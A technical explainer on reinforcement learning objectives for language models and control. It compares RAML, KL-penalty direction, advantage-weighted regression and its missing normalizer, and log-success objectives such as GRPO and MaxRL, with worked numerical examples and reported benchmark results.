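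The reinterpretation also predicts that each method does best on its own measure, and the experiments mostly support this. On German–English translation, RAML raised BLEU from 27.66 to 28.77, but its share of exact matches fell from 3.79% to 3.35%. On parsing, it also got more individual grammatical links right but fewer whole sentences. The exception was named entity recognition, which finds names of people and places in text. There, RAML improved both measures.

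### One objective for maximum likelihood, RAML and policy gradient

Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, obtain all three methods from a single objective, long before the recent unified formulas for language models. It contains the policy π and an auxiliary distribution q:

L(q, π) = E_q[R] − α × KL(q ‖ π) + β × H(q)

Training alternates between two steps. One finds the best q for the current policy,

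q(y) ∝ exp( [ α log π(y | x) + R(y) ] / (α + β) )

and the other fits the policy to q by maximum likelihood. The choice of R, α and β determines the method. The last column of the table gives q in the running example, starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Method | Reward R | α | β | q for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 for the correct output, −∞ for any other | near 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
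| RAML | Task reward | near 0 | τ = 1 | (0.042, 0.114, 0.844) |
| Softmax policy gradient | Task reward | 1 | 0 | (0.175, 0.238, 0.587) |

Softmax policy gradient, a relative of REINFORCE, maximizes log E_π[exp(R)]. Ordinary policy gradient fits the framework only with what Tan and colleagues call "moderate approximation". One way to see the connection is that exp(R) is roughly 1 + R for small rewards, and the 1 drops out of the average update like any other baseline.

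The policy-fitting step uses forward KL in every row, but the rows differ in whether the target q moves. With α near zero, the policy drops out of the formula for q, so the target stays fixed. With α = 1, q starts from the current policy and moves with it. Training therefore ends in different places: RAML stops when C has a probability of 0.844, whereas softmax policy gradient tilts the policy again in every round until it always answers C.

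The framework therefore describes a family of objectives with different optima. It includes maximum likelihood only because R may be −∞ for every output outside the data. If R can be chosen that freely, almost any training set can be expressed as a reward, so the fact that maximum likelihood fits the framework doesn't show that imitation maximizes the score users care about.

Tan and colleagues also compared RAML with self-critic, a policy-gradient method, which the RAML experiments had not done. On German–English translation, RAML reached a BLEU score of 32.51, self-critic 32.23 and maximum likelihood 31.99. On summarization, measured by overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L), self-critic scored 32.79, RAML 32.49 and maximum likelihood 32.32. RAML and self-critic each did better on one task, and the gaps between them are about as large as the variation across five runs, so neither direction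 of the KL divergence was clearly better. Tan and colleagues' own method scored highest on both tasks (33.35 and 32.95). It starts near maximum likelihood and gradually gives more influence to the task reward and the model's own samples.

### Reversing the penalty in language model training

Papers on language models use "forward" and "reverse" for two different comparisons. One is between the policy and its target, as in RAML. The other is between the policy and the reference policy, where the KL divergence is a penalty on the reward. Reversing the penalty doesn't reverse the fit. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, prove that maximizing reward minus β × KL(π_ref ‖ π) is not a forward-KL fit to any fixed target. Its optimum is

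π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the running example at β = 1, Λ is about 4.15.

Some experiments support the familiar account that a forward penalty preserves variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with a reverse penalty solved problems in a single style, while those trained with a forward penalty kept several. The reverse-penalty models also did worse on problems unlike those in the training set. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences from the reference policy while training with a reverse penalty. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. This suggests that the policy's outputs stayed close to the reference's, but that it stopped producing some outputs the reference would have produced.

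GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that the direction is the main cause. The mode-seeking and mode-covering pictures usually show a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. When they gave the model a separate probability for every outcome, both directions recovered both peaks. A language model is much closer to this flexible case, so they look for the loss of variety in the target itself. With the usual reverse penalty, the optimal policy satisfies

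π(y₁) / π(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] × exp( [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] / β )

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. If their rewards are equal, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference policy, whatever β is, and the same is true with a forward penalty. β can make two responses equally likely only when the one with the higher reward is less likely under the reference policy. In the running example, B and C are equally likely at β ≈ 1.82.

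They tested this by rewarding a model of 3 billion parameters for answering either 1 or 2. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The formula alone predicts that the two answers keep their original ratio, so a complete collapse also requires a very lopsided start or some drift during training. To fix this, they increase the reward of each good response by an amount that offsets its rarity under the reference policy, which makes all good responses equally likely in the target. With this change, many runs gave both answers about equally often, and variety improved under either penalty.

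The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more cautious than the preprint. It says the penalty shapes both the target distribution and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes, so the penalty's direction still has some effect. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* likewise argues that neither direction prevents a model from collapsing onto one solution strategy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward, and says a KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

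More variety isn't always better. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept the model's entropy too high.

The direction of the fit has a clearer effect when the target excludes some responses. If the target is the reference model's distribution restricted to correct responses, the reverse KL is infinite for any policy that sometimes answers incorrectly, while the forward KL is finite as long as the policy gives every correct response some probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore rules out reverse KL as an objective for this target and suggests forward KL as a way to avoid mode collapse. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses a family of divergences that runs from one direction to the other. It recovers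 the REINFORCE update close to the reverse end. The forward end preserves more of the original model's variety but loses some precision, much as the forward fit to the switches covered both modes and failed half the time.

### Is it the direction or the samples?

For whole responses, changing the direction of the KL divergence also changes the source of the samples, which makes experiments hard to interpret. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) studied how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. Contrary to the usual intuition, supervised fine-tuning, which the paper treats as forward KL, caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which it treats as reverse KL. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on an arithmetic puzzle gained 25.5 percentage points on the puzzle and lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks. With GRPO, a policy-gradient method that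 uses the average reward of a group of responses as its baseline, the model gained 60.4 points and lost nothing on the other tasks.

A simulation with bell curves suggests why the intuition failed. Chen and colleagues represented old knowledge and the new task as two separate peaks. When the policy was a single bell curve, minimizing forward KL caused slightly less forgetting. The policy lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak, compared with 0.70 under reverse KL. When the policy had two bell curves, one of them already on the old peak, it lost 0.12 of that overlap under forward KL, while reverse KL left the old peak largely intact. The samples for forward KL came only from the new task, as they typically do in fine-tuning, so nothing in the data kept the policy on the old peak.

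Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in forgetting to the training samples. Removing the KL penalty had little effect in most of their tests, and plain REINFORCE also caused much less forgetting than fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on its own correct responses, refreshed at the start of each epoch, forgot little or nothing.

Zucchet and Linderman find the opposite for a different outcome, the entropy of a student model that learns from a teacher. The direction of the KL divergence affected the student's entropy more than the source of the text did. They could vary the two separately because they compared the models' next-token distributions at every position of a text. The two findings are compatible, since a model can lose variety on one task without forgetting others. But fine-tuning on fresh correct responses does not isolate the effect of sampling, because refreshing the samples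 also brings the objective closer to reward maximization. With samples from the current policy, it takes the same average step as REINFORCE, up to a scale factor.

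## What changes when the weights are exponentiated advantages?

Weighting each action by the exponential of its advantage turns fitting the exponentially tilted target into an ordinary supervised learning problem that can be solved with data from old policies. The weights are always positive, so each action in the data contributes an update that raises its own probability, with better actions weighted more heavily. The approach works well on simulated control tasks when data are plentiful. It does much worse when the data contain only one action per state, because there are no others to compare that action with.

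The best-known method of this kind is advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which Peng and colleagues published in 2019.

### Two earlier methods

In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) derived exponential weights from a limit on how far one update may move the policy. Their method, REPS, maximizes expected reward while keeping the KL divergence between the new and observed distributions of states and actions below a chosen limit ε. The solution multiplies each action's observed probability by exp(δ/η) and renormalizes within each state, where δ is the reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Minimizing one convex function gives both the value function and the temperature η, so the trainer sets the step size through ε and does not have to choose η. In the running example, ε = 0.77 gives η = 1, and ε = 0.16 gives η = 2. REPS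 beat two policy-gradient methods on three small problems, but it was sensitive to its starting policy. In a table tennis task, its success rate rose from about 24% to about 39% and then stalled, while better starting policies led to rates of up to 59%.

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO; Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to deep networks. MPO draws states from stored experience and changes only the action probabilities. It learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the return of any action, so it can compare several actions in the same state without trying them in the environment. It then fits the policy to the tilted target by maximum likelihood, with a second KL limit to avoid overfitting the sampled actions. On a simulated obstacle course for a two-legged walker, MPO needed about 70,000 trajectories to do as well as PPO with about a million.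 *V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) introduced an on-policy version that learns only the value of each state.

### How AWR works

AWR is simpler than either method. It uses a fixed temperature, doesn't learn a Q function and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for about 2,000 time steps and add the results to a replay buffer, which holds the latest 50,000.
2. Fit a value function V(s) to the returns in the buffer by least squares.
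3. Fit the policy to the actions in the buffer by maximum likelihood, giving each action the weight

w = min( exp( (R − V(s)) / β ), 20 )

R is the return that followed the action, and R − V(s) estimates the action's advantage. Peng and colleagues set β to 0.05 in all their experiments. They capped the weights at 20 because very large weights can make the gradients explode, and they reduced the noise in R by combining observed rewards with the predictions of the previous value function.

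Without the cap, the target in each state is

π*(a | s) = μ(a | s) × exp( A(s, a) / β ) / Z(s)

where A is the advantage and μ is the mixture of past policies that filled the buffer. The reference policy is therefore the buffer itself. A larger buffer changes more slowly, which makes training steadier but also holds the policy back.

The derivation uses an action's average return, but the buffer usually holds a single noisy return. Exponentiating single returns favours risky actions, as exact inference did in the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, and subtracting a baseline doesn't help. MPO has less of this problem because it averages over random outcomes with its Q function before exponentiating.

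### What the baseline does

In REINFORCE, subtracting a baseline can make a weight negative. In AWR, the baseline is inside the exponential, where subtraction becomes division:

exp( (r − b) / β ) = exp( r / β ) / exp( b / β )

Normalization cancels the extra factor, as it does for any constant subtracted from the rewards. In the running example at β = 1, with the average reward of 1.6 as the baseline, the weights are:

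| Answer | Current probability | Weight without baseline | Weight with baseline | Target, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2.72 | 0.55 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.3 | 7.39 | 1.49 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.1 | 54.60 | 11.02 | 0.587 |

Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, write the AWR target with the advantage and the MPO target with Q. The two targets are identical if the policy, temperature and value estimates are the same, because the advantage differs from Q only by the state's value, which cancels when the target is normalized.

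The baseline does change how much each state counts. Suppose a second prompt's answers earn 11, 12 and 14. Their weights relative to each other are the same as before, but without a baseline they weigh about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as much as those of the first prompt. A network that shares its parameters across prompts would learn almost entirely from the second one. Subtracting each prompt's average reward gives the two equal influence. In control tasks the imbalance can arise within a single run, since a robot running well has a much higher expected return than one about to fall.

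The cap on the weights complicates this account, because it is applied after the baseline is subtracted. At β = 0.05, a weight reaches the cap of 20 once the advantage reaches 0.15. Without a baseline, A, B and C would all get the maximum weight, so AWR would imitate its data. With the baseline, A's weight is close to zero while B and C both get 20, and the target becomes (0, 0.75, 0.25). B is three times as likely as C only because it was three times as common in the data. At this temperature, capped AWR is close to a filter that keeps above-average answers and weights them equally.

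How often this happens depends on the scale of the advantages. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) reports that AWR rescales the advantages in each batch to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If so, and if the advantages are roughly normal, at β = 0.05 about 44% of samples get the maximum weight and another 44% get a weight below 1/20.

### The missing normalizer

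Fitting the target by forward KL calls for the weight exp(A/β) / Z(s). The loss that Peng and colleagues published leaves out Z(s), which disappears between two lines of the derivation without comment. Ignoring the cap, AWR therefore minimizes

sum over s of d(s) × Z(s) × KL( π*(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) )

where d(s) is how often state s occurs in the data. The target in each state is still correct, but states with a large Z(s) count for more. Because advantages average zero within a state, Z(s) is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all the actions taken there are equally good. When the advantages are small compared with β, it is about 1 + Var(A) / (2β²). In the example, it is 1.88 at β = 1 and 13.0 at β = 0.5. AWR thus pays more attention to states in which the choice of action matters.

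Omitting Z(s) changes the result only when the policy can't match every target. Suppose the network can't distinguish the example prompt from another prompt on which A, B and C all earn the same reward. With Z(s), the best compromise gives C a probability of 0.34. Without it, C gets 0.42, and the expected reward on the example prompt rises from 2.30 to 2.51, while the expected reward on the other prompt stays the same. Omitting Z(s) can also do harm, for instance when a single lucky return makes Z(s) large.

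*AWAC* (2020), which adds a learned Q function to AWR, notes that earlier work had dropped Z(s) without specific justification, and compares training with and without it on three robot-hand tasks. The success rates were 98%, 95% and 54% without Z(s), and 84%, 0% and 0% with it. The differences may not come from the objective alone, because a trainer has to estimate Z(s) and any error in the estimate affects the weights.

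*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) sets Z(s) to 1 and argues that this is harmless when the advantages are small compared with the temperature β. But the weights are then close to 1 + A/β, so the update is imitation of the sampler plus a small policy-gradient term, and the exponential has little effect. The paper also observes that the policy changes very slowly under this condition.

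Normalizing over a batch divides the weights of all states by the same number, so it doesn't restore the missing factor. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this normalization the standard implementation of AWAC and points out that it adds bias and variance. The paper instead proposes drawing training examples in proportion to their exponentiated advantages and imitating them with equal weights. This still favours states with a large Z(s), since their examples are drawn more often.

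### Results on simulated control tasks

Peng and colleagues compared AWR with other algorithms on six standard tasks, most of which involve making a simulated body run or hop. TD3 and SAC are off-policy methods that improve the policy by following the gradient of a learned Q function. The table gives final returns averaged over five training runs.

| Task | AWR | Reward-weighted regression | PPO | TD3 | SAC |
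|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9136 | 1400 | 4920 | 4309 | 9297 |
| Hopper | 3405 | 605 | 1391 | 935 | 2769 |
| Walker2d | 5813 | 406 | 2617 | 4212 | 5805 |
| Ant | 5067 | 181 | 1161 | 4285 | 5909 |
| Humanoid | 4996 | 509 | 695 | 81 | 8048 |
| LunarLander | 229 | 185 | 121 | – | – |

AWR scored higher than PPO and reward-weighted regression on every task. It roughly matched SAC on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but scored far lower on Humanoid. It also did well at making animated characters copy recorded movements. On a humanoid's spin kick, it scored 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.70 for PPO and 0.05 for reward-weighted regression.

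The gap between AWR and reward-weighted regression doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because AWR also reuses old data and has less noisy return estimates. Peng and colleagues therefore removed these components one at a time. Removing the baseline or the replay buffer hurt performance most, while AWR with plain observed returns stayed competitive on some tasks. Training on only the latest batch could become unstable, possibly because the policy overfitted the smaller dataset. The baseline's importance is surprising, since in theory it doesn't change the target in any state. It probably helps by balancing the influence of different states and keeping the weights in a range where the cap doesn't make them equal.

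AWR can also learn from a fixed dataset, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. There it amounts to behaviour cloning with larger weights on better actions. Peng and colleagues gave it a million time steps per task from policies trained with SAC, and it matched or beat those policies. It also did about as well as two offline algorithms that are more complex. However, the data came from trained policies, and plain behaviour cloning often beat standard reinforcement learning methods on this data, so the results are weaker evidence of how well AWR learns from poor data.

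### When each state appears only once

Kozakowski and colleagues prove that AWR's weights have no effect on a policy that fits the buffer completely if each state in the buffer appears with only one action. This is nearly always the case when states are camera images or precise joint positions. The likelihood is highest when the policy gives each state's action probability 1, whatever positive weight that action has, so the policy copies the bad actions along with the good ones.

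The reason is the same as for the baseline. Normalizing within a state that has only one action would turn any weight into 1. The weights can then help only by determining which states the network fits most closely when it cannot fit them all or training stops early. The same applies to a language model trained on one response per prompt. If it memorizes the data, exponential weights do not change the policy it learns on those prompts.

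To test this, Kozakowski and colleagues built a game called BitFlip. The player sees N bits and flips one in each of five steps, earning 1 for turning a 0 into a 1 and losing 1 for the reverse. The best strategy is obvious, but with many bits, states rarely repeat. AWR's scores started to fall at 8 bits, and at 20 to 30 bits it struggled to set even one bit correctly.

Their remedy, Q-value weighted regression (QWR), learns a Q function and compares several actions in each stored state, much as MPO does. It still scored well on BitFlip with 30 bits. After a million time steps on Humanoid, it reached a return of 5675, against 639 for AWR and 5376 for SAC. On HalfCheetah it reached 4511, better than AWR's 2506 but well behind SAC's 10,433. AWR's final return on HalfCheetah in the earlier table was 9136, which shows how much data it needs.

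### Weighted cloning or the gradient of a value function?

A trainer with a good Q function can use it to adjust the policy's actions directly instead of using it for weighting. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared AWR with DDPG+BC, which changes the policy's action in the direction that raises Q and adds an imitation term to keep it near the data. Both methods started from the same value functions, so any difference in results came from how they turned values into a policy. The researchers tuned each method separately, and the comparison took 15,488 training runs on eight tasks.

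DDPG+BC did as well as AWR or better in 15 of 16 settings. The gap was largest on data from exploratory policies, which contain many poor actions. On one such walking task, DDPG+BC scored 191 and AWR 99. On a kitchen task the scores were 86 and 80, and on a robot manipulation task AWR was ahead by 23 to 20. Giving AWR better value functions often helped it less than giving it more data for the policy. Park and colleagues suggest three reasons:

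- **Averaging:** AWR's actions stay within the range of the actions in the data, while DDPG+BC can move beyond it. Peters and Schaal had valued this limit because it protects robots from dangerous commands.
- **Few useful samples:** A handful of very large weights can dominate training. In the running example at β = 1, 100 weighted samples are worth about 27 equally weighted ones, and at β = 0.5 only about 11.
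- **Positive weights:** AWR can raise the likelihood of every action in the data, which is the cloning problem that Kozakowski and colleagues had identified.

Park and colleagues advise against ever using value-weighted cloning. Their evidence is strong for continuous actions and fixed datasets, but the advice doesn't carry over easily to language models, because there is no small step from one token to a slightly better one. For the same reason, Peng and colleagues did not run TD3 and SAC on LunarLander, which has discrete actions. The averaging problem disappears when actions are chosen from a list, but the other two problems remain.

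### Newer versions in robotics and language models

*FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) goes back to weighted fitting for simulated robots because a Q function can predict returns accurately and still have the wrong slope. It draws up to 16 actions per state from the latest policy and normalizes the exponential weights within each state, which restores the Z(s) that AWR leaves out. It also raises the temperature when too few samples carry most of the weight.

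In the experiments, REPPO used the same network designs as FERPO but followed the gradient of the Q function. FERPO averaged 897.7 on 22 control tasks, against 891.0 for REPPO and at most 542.8 for PPO. On eight manipulation tasks, the success rates were 95.7% for FERPO, 95.5% for REPPO and 84.6% for PPO. REPPO did better on four humanoid walking tasks, scoring 34.6 against FERPO's 33.2. Weighted fitting can therefore compete with methods that follow the Q function's gradient when each state comes with several newly sampled actions. This doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, who studied fixed datasets.

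The form of the target also affects the return. FERPO adds an entropy bonus that favours rarer actions, and without it the target has the same form as AWR's. On one of the humanoid tasks, removing the bonus lowered the return from 34.8 to 30.3, while halving the number of actions per state from 16 to 8 lowered it only to 34.3.

No weighting scheme can promote an action that the sampler never produces. Sanokowski and colleagues show this in a one-dimensional problem with two good regions, where the policy starts near the worse one. The exact target would move the policy towards the better region, but batches of 1,024 samples from the policy gave the right direction only 26.4% of the time. Doubling the spread of the sampling distribution and correcting the weights for the change raised this to 98.9%.

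Some recent methods weight below-average samples differently. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026), which trains generative models to control robots, keeps only actions with positive advantages. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses a scheme for language models that exponentiates the rewards of a group of responses, normalizes the weights to sum to 1, and then subtracts the average weight. Suppose two of ten responses are correct, the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and the temperature is 1. Each correct response starts with a weight of 0.202 and each wrong one with 0.074. Subtracting the average of 0.1 leaves +0.102 and −0.026. Training can therefore push wrong responses down when the baseline is subtracted outside the exponential, but not when it is subtracted inside, because every weight then stays positive.

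*Beyond Normalization* (2026) treats the normalizer as useful information and learns Z(x) for each question. It does so by minimizing the squared error in the equation that defines the tilted target:

( log Z(x) + log π(y | x) − log π_old(y | x) − r(x, y) / β )²

Before training changes the policy, the best value for the learned log Z(x) is the average reward divided by β, which is 1.6 in the running example at β = 1. Once the policy matches the target, the best value is the true log Z(x), 2.23. When rewards are 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the starting value is the success probability divided by β, so the learned normalizer also measures how hard the question is for the model.

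## Is training maximizing the average success rate or its logarithm?

Training can maximize either one, depending on what the trainer divides by. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. Summing the score functions of the correct responses and dividing by the number of all responses estimates the gradient of the success probability p. Dividing by the number of correct responses instead estimates the gradient of log p. For one prompt, the two gradients point in the same direction. Across many prompts, training differs because the gradient of log p is 1/p times as long, which puts far more weight on prompts that the model seldom gets right.

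The second gradient is the imitation step towards the reward-weighted target, which equals the policy gradient divided by J. Since ∇ log J = ∇J / J, that step is the gradient of log J, and with right-or-wrong rewards it becomes

∇ log p = ∇p / p = average of ∇ log π(y | x) over correct responses

Consider an easy prompt with success probability p = 0.5 and a hard one with p = 0.01. Suppose a change to the model raises the hard prompt's p to 0.02 but lowers the easy one's to 0.4. The average success probability falls from 0.255 to 0.21, but the average logarithm rises because the product of the two probabilities goes from 0.005 to 0.008.

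### A sum or a product

In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) described the difference as a sum versus a product. They trained a network to turn instructions into short programs that move people or objects around a small simulated world. The training data gave the correct final state but not the program that produces it. Reinforcement learning maximizes the sum, over all examples, of the probability of reaching the correct state. Maximum marginal likelihood, which treats the program as a hidden variable, maximizes the product of the same probabilities.

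The product gives every example the same total weight, however unlikely the model is to solve it. But it doesn't change how that weight is divided among an example's successful programs, which was the harder problem. On average, at least 1,600 programs reached the correct final state of each example, almost all by coincidence. If the instruction is to move the man in the yellow hat, a program that moves whoever wears a red shirt may happen to pick the same man. Guu and colleagues call such programs spurious. Short programs start out more probable because they involve fewer choices, so a spurious program can easily be 100 times as probable as the correct one. Dividing by p scales both programs' weights equally, so under either objective about 99% of the update goes to the spurious program.

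Their remedy raises the weights of the successful programs to a power β and renormalizes:

q(z) ∝ π(z | x)^β, for successful programs z

At β = 1 this is marginal likelihood, and at β = 0 every successful program gets the same weight. At β = 0.25, if one successful program is 100 times as probable as another, it gets only about 3 times the weight. The update is the gradient of (1/β) × log( sum of π(z | x)^β ), so for β below 1 it depends on both the total probability of the successful programs and how evenly the model spreads that probability among them. It therefore goes beyond marginal likelihood rather than falling between marginal likelihood and expected reward.

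The table shows the percentage of test examples in three simulated worlds that ended in the correct state after five instructions. All four versions found their programs with the same partly random search.

| Weights | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Marginal likelihood (β = 1) | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| β = 0.25 | 48.9 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| β = 0 | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

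The first row understates how well expected reward can work, because an untrained network gives a tiny probability to every program the search finds, and weighting by that probability leaves almost no update. Ordinary REINFORCE, which samples its programs, scored 44.6%, 37.3% and 33.9%, about the same as marginal likelihood with standard search (47.3%, 32.2% and 32.5%), but it needed extra random exploration to learn anything. The complete method of Guu and colleagues, with randomized search and a tuned β, reached 52.9%, 37.1% and 46.2%.

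A model could also have a high success probability without understanding the instruction. On one training example, the model trained with marginal likelihood and standard search put 89% of its probability on a single spurious program. It was more likely to reach the correct state than the model trained with β = 0, which spread its probability over several programs, including correct ones. But on test examples it identified people only by position, never by their shirts or hats. Neither the sum nor the product can discourage spurious programs, because both depend only on the final state.

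### The objective behind each weighting rule

With right-or-wrong rewards, the success probability p determines the whole distribution of rewards for a prompt (*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). An objective that depends only on that distribution is therefore a function h(p). *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular algorithms each maximize the average of h(p) over prompts, and derives the increasing function h for each one. By the chain rule, the gradient for one prompt is h′(p) × ∇p, so the slope of h is the prompt's weight.

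REINFORCE has h(p) = p and gives every prompt a weight of 1. If the trainer instead keeps sampling responses to each prompt until a fixed number are correct, and then imitates the correct ones, h(p) = log p and the prompt's weight is 1/p.

Besides using the group's average reward as its baseline, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a very large group, the average is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the average update is

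average of [ (r − p) / √(p(1 − p)) ] × ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

Subtracting p does not change the average gradient because p is a baseline, and the average of r × ∇ log π is ∇p. Dividing by √(p(1 − p)) therefore makes GRPO's average gradient ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO maximizes that function. The weight on ∇p is about 10 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, so very easy prompts get as much extra weight as very hard ones.

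Real groups are much smaller, which matters most for hard prompts. If one response in eight is correct, the group's standard deviation is 0.33, while the true value at p = 0.01 is 0.10. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for finite groups. For a group of M responses, the weight on ∇p is

sum over s from 0 to M − 1 of P(s) × (b_s − a_s)

where P(s) is the probability that s of the other M − 1 responses are correct, b_s is the weight that a correct response would then get, and a_s is the weight that a wrong one would get. For GRPO with eight responses, this comes to only about 2.6 at p = 0.01.

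Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain p. With one prompt, every increasing h has the same best policy. With many prompts and a flexible enough model, every increasing h is highest when the model always answers correctly. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard losses for classifiers, neither of which is best for every task. The choice can still matter when the model can't solve every prompt or when training stops early, and at least one of these is true of most language model training.

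They also question whether log p should be called a likelihood when a prompt has several correct responses. One defence is Dayan and Hinton's reading of expectation-maximization, which treats success as the observed event and the response as the hidden variable. But their proof concerns the logarithm of the total expected reward, and the same policy maximizes both that logarithm and the expected reward itself. The objective changes only when the trainer takes the logarithm separately for each prompt and then averages.

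### Dividing by the number of successes

A trainer who samples until the first success needs 100 responses on average for the hard prompt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* avoids this open-ended sampling with a method called MaxRL, which draws a fixed number N of responses and averages the score functions of the K correct ones. If K is zero, the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient.

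The proof that this works is short. When K is at least 1, the correct responses are independent draws from the policy's distribution over correct responses, so their average score function is an unbiased estimate of ∇ log p. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so

average update = [ 1 − (1 − p)^N ] × ∇ log p = { [ 1 − (1 − p)^N ] / p } × ∇p

For the hard prompt, eight responses include at least one success only 7.7% of the time, so the average weight is 7.7 rather than 1/p = 100. The average weight approaches 1/p as the number of responses N grows, but it never exceeds N.

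There is another way to describe what MaxRL maximizes. Let pass@k be the probability that at least one of k responses is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The series for the logarithm is

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)² / 2 + (1 − p)³ / 3 + … ]

and each power (1 − p)^k is the probability that k responses all fail. Taking gradients gives

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2) ∇pass@2 + (1/3) ∇pass@3 + …

REINFORCE optimizes the first term, and MaxRL with N responses optimizes the first N terms. More responses make both methods less noisy, but they change only MaxRL's objective, bringing it closer to the logarithm. Davis and Recht published the same finite-sample objective, up to a constant, four months before MaxRL appeared.

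In practice, Tajwar and colleagues also subtract a baseline, so each response gets the weight (reward − group average) / group average. If one response in eight is correct, the correct one gets +7 and each wrong one gets −1. Plain REINFORCE with the same baseline would use +0.875 and −0.125, and GRPO about +2.65 and −0.38. They skip groups with no correct response, which removes the last term of the series, so training with eight responses per group optimizes only the first seven terms. The table compares the resulting weights on ∇p.

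| Method | Easy prompt (p = 0.5) | Hard prompt (p = 0.01) | Hard ÷ easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| GRPO, 8 responses | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| MaxRL, 8 responses, no baseline | 2.0 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| MaxRL, 8 responses, as run | 2.0 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Logarithm | 2 | 100 | 50 |

### What MaxRL achieved

Image classification is a direct test because each image has one correct label, so maximizing log p is ordinary imitation. Tajwar and colleagues trained a classifier from scratch on ImageNet, where an untrained model picks the right label about once in 1,000 tries. REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with very many samples per image. MaxRL nearly matched imitation with at least 1,024 samples per image.

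They then trained a small network to navigate mazes, and a 360-million-parameter language model to solve school-level word problems (GSM8K). The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in many. PKPO maximizes pass@k for a chosen k, here 16.

| Method | Mazes, 1 attempt | Mazes, 256 attempts | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
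| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

MaxRL's gains on GSM8K were small for a single attempt and very large for many. GRPO pushed most training problems towards certain success or certain failure, while MaxRL kept many in between. MaxRL improved more slowly at first and overtook the other methods only after about 30 passes through the data.

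On harder mathematics, with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and 16 responses per prompt, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same coverage. Given 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 competition, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 27 after MaxRL and 23 after GRPO, the same number as before any reinforcement learning.

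### How can the logarithm win on average success?

REINFORCE maximizes the average success probability, yet MaxRL scored higher on that measure. A model with one logit per prompt shows how this can happen. If p is the logistic function of the logit, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) and the gradient of log p is 1 − p. For the hard prompt, where p = 0.01, these are 0.0099 and 0.99. With exact averages and a small learning rate η, raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 108/η steps on expected reward but only 5.6/η on the logarithm. Starting from 0.001, as on ImageNet, it takes about 1,013/η steps on expected reward and 7.9/η on the logarithm. Expected reward has the right optimum, but training on it can take a very long time to get there. With eight sampled responses per prompt, however, MaxRL's weight is at most 8, so it can speed up this climb at most eightfold.

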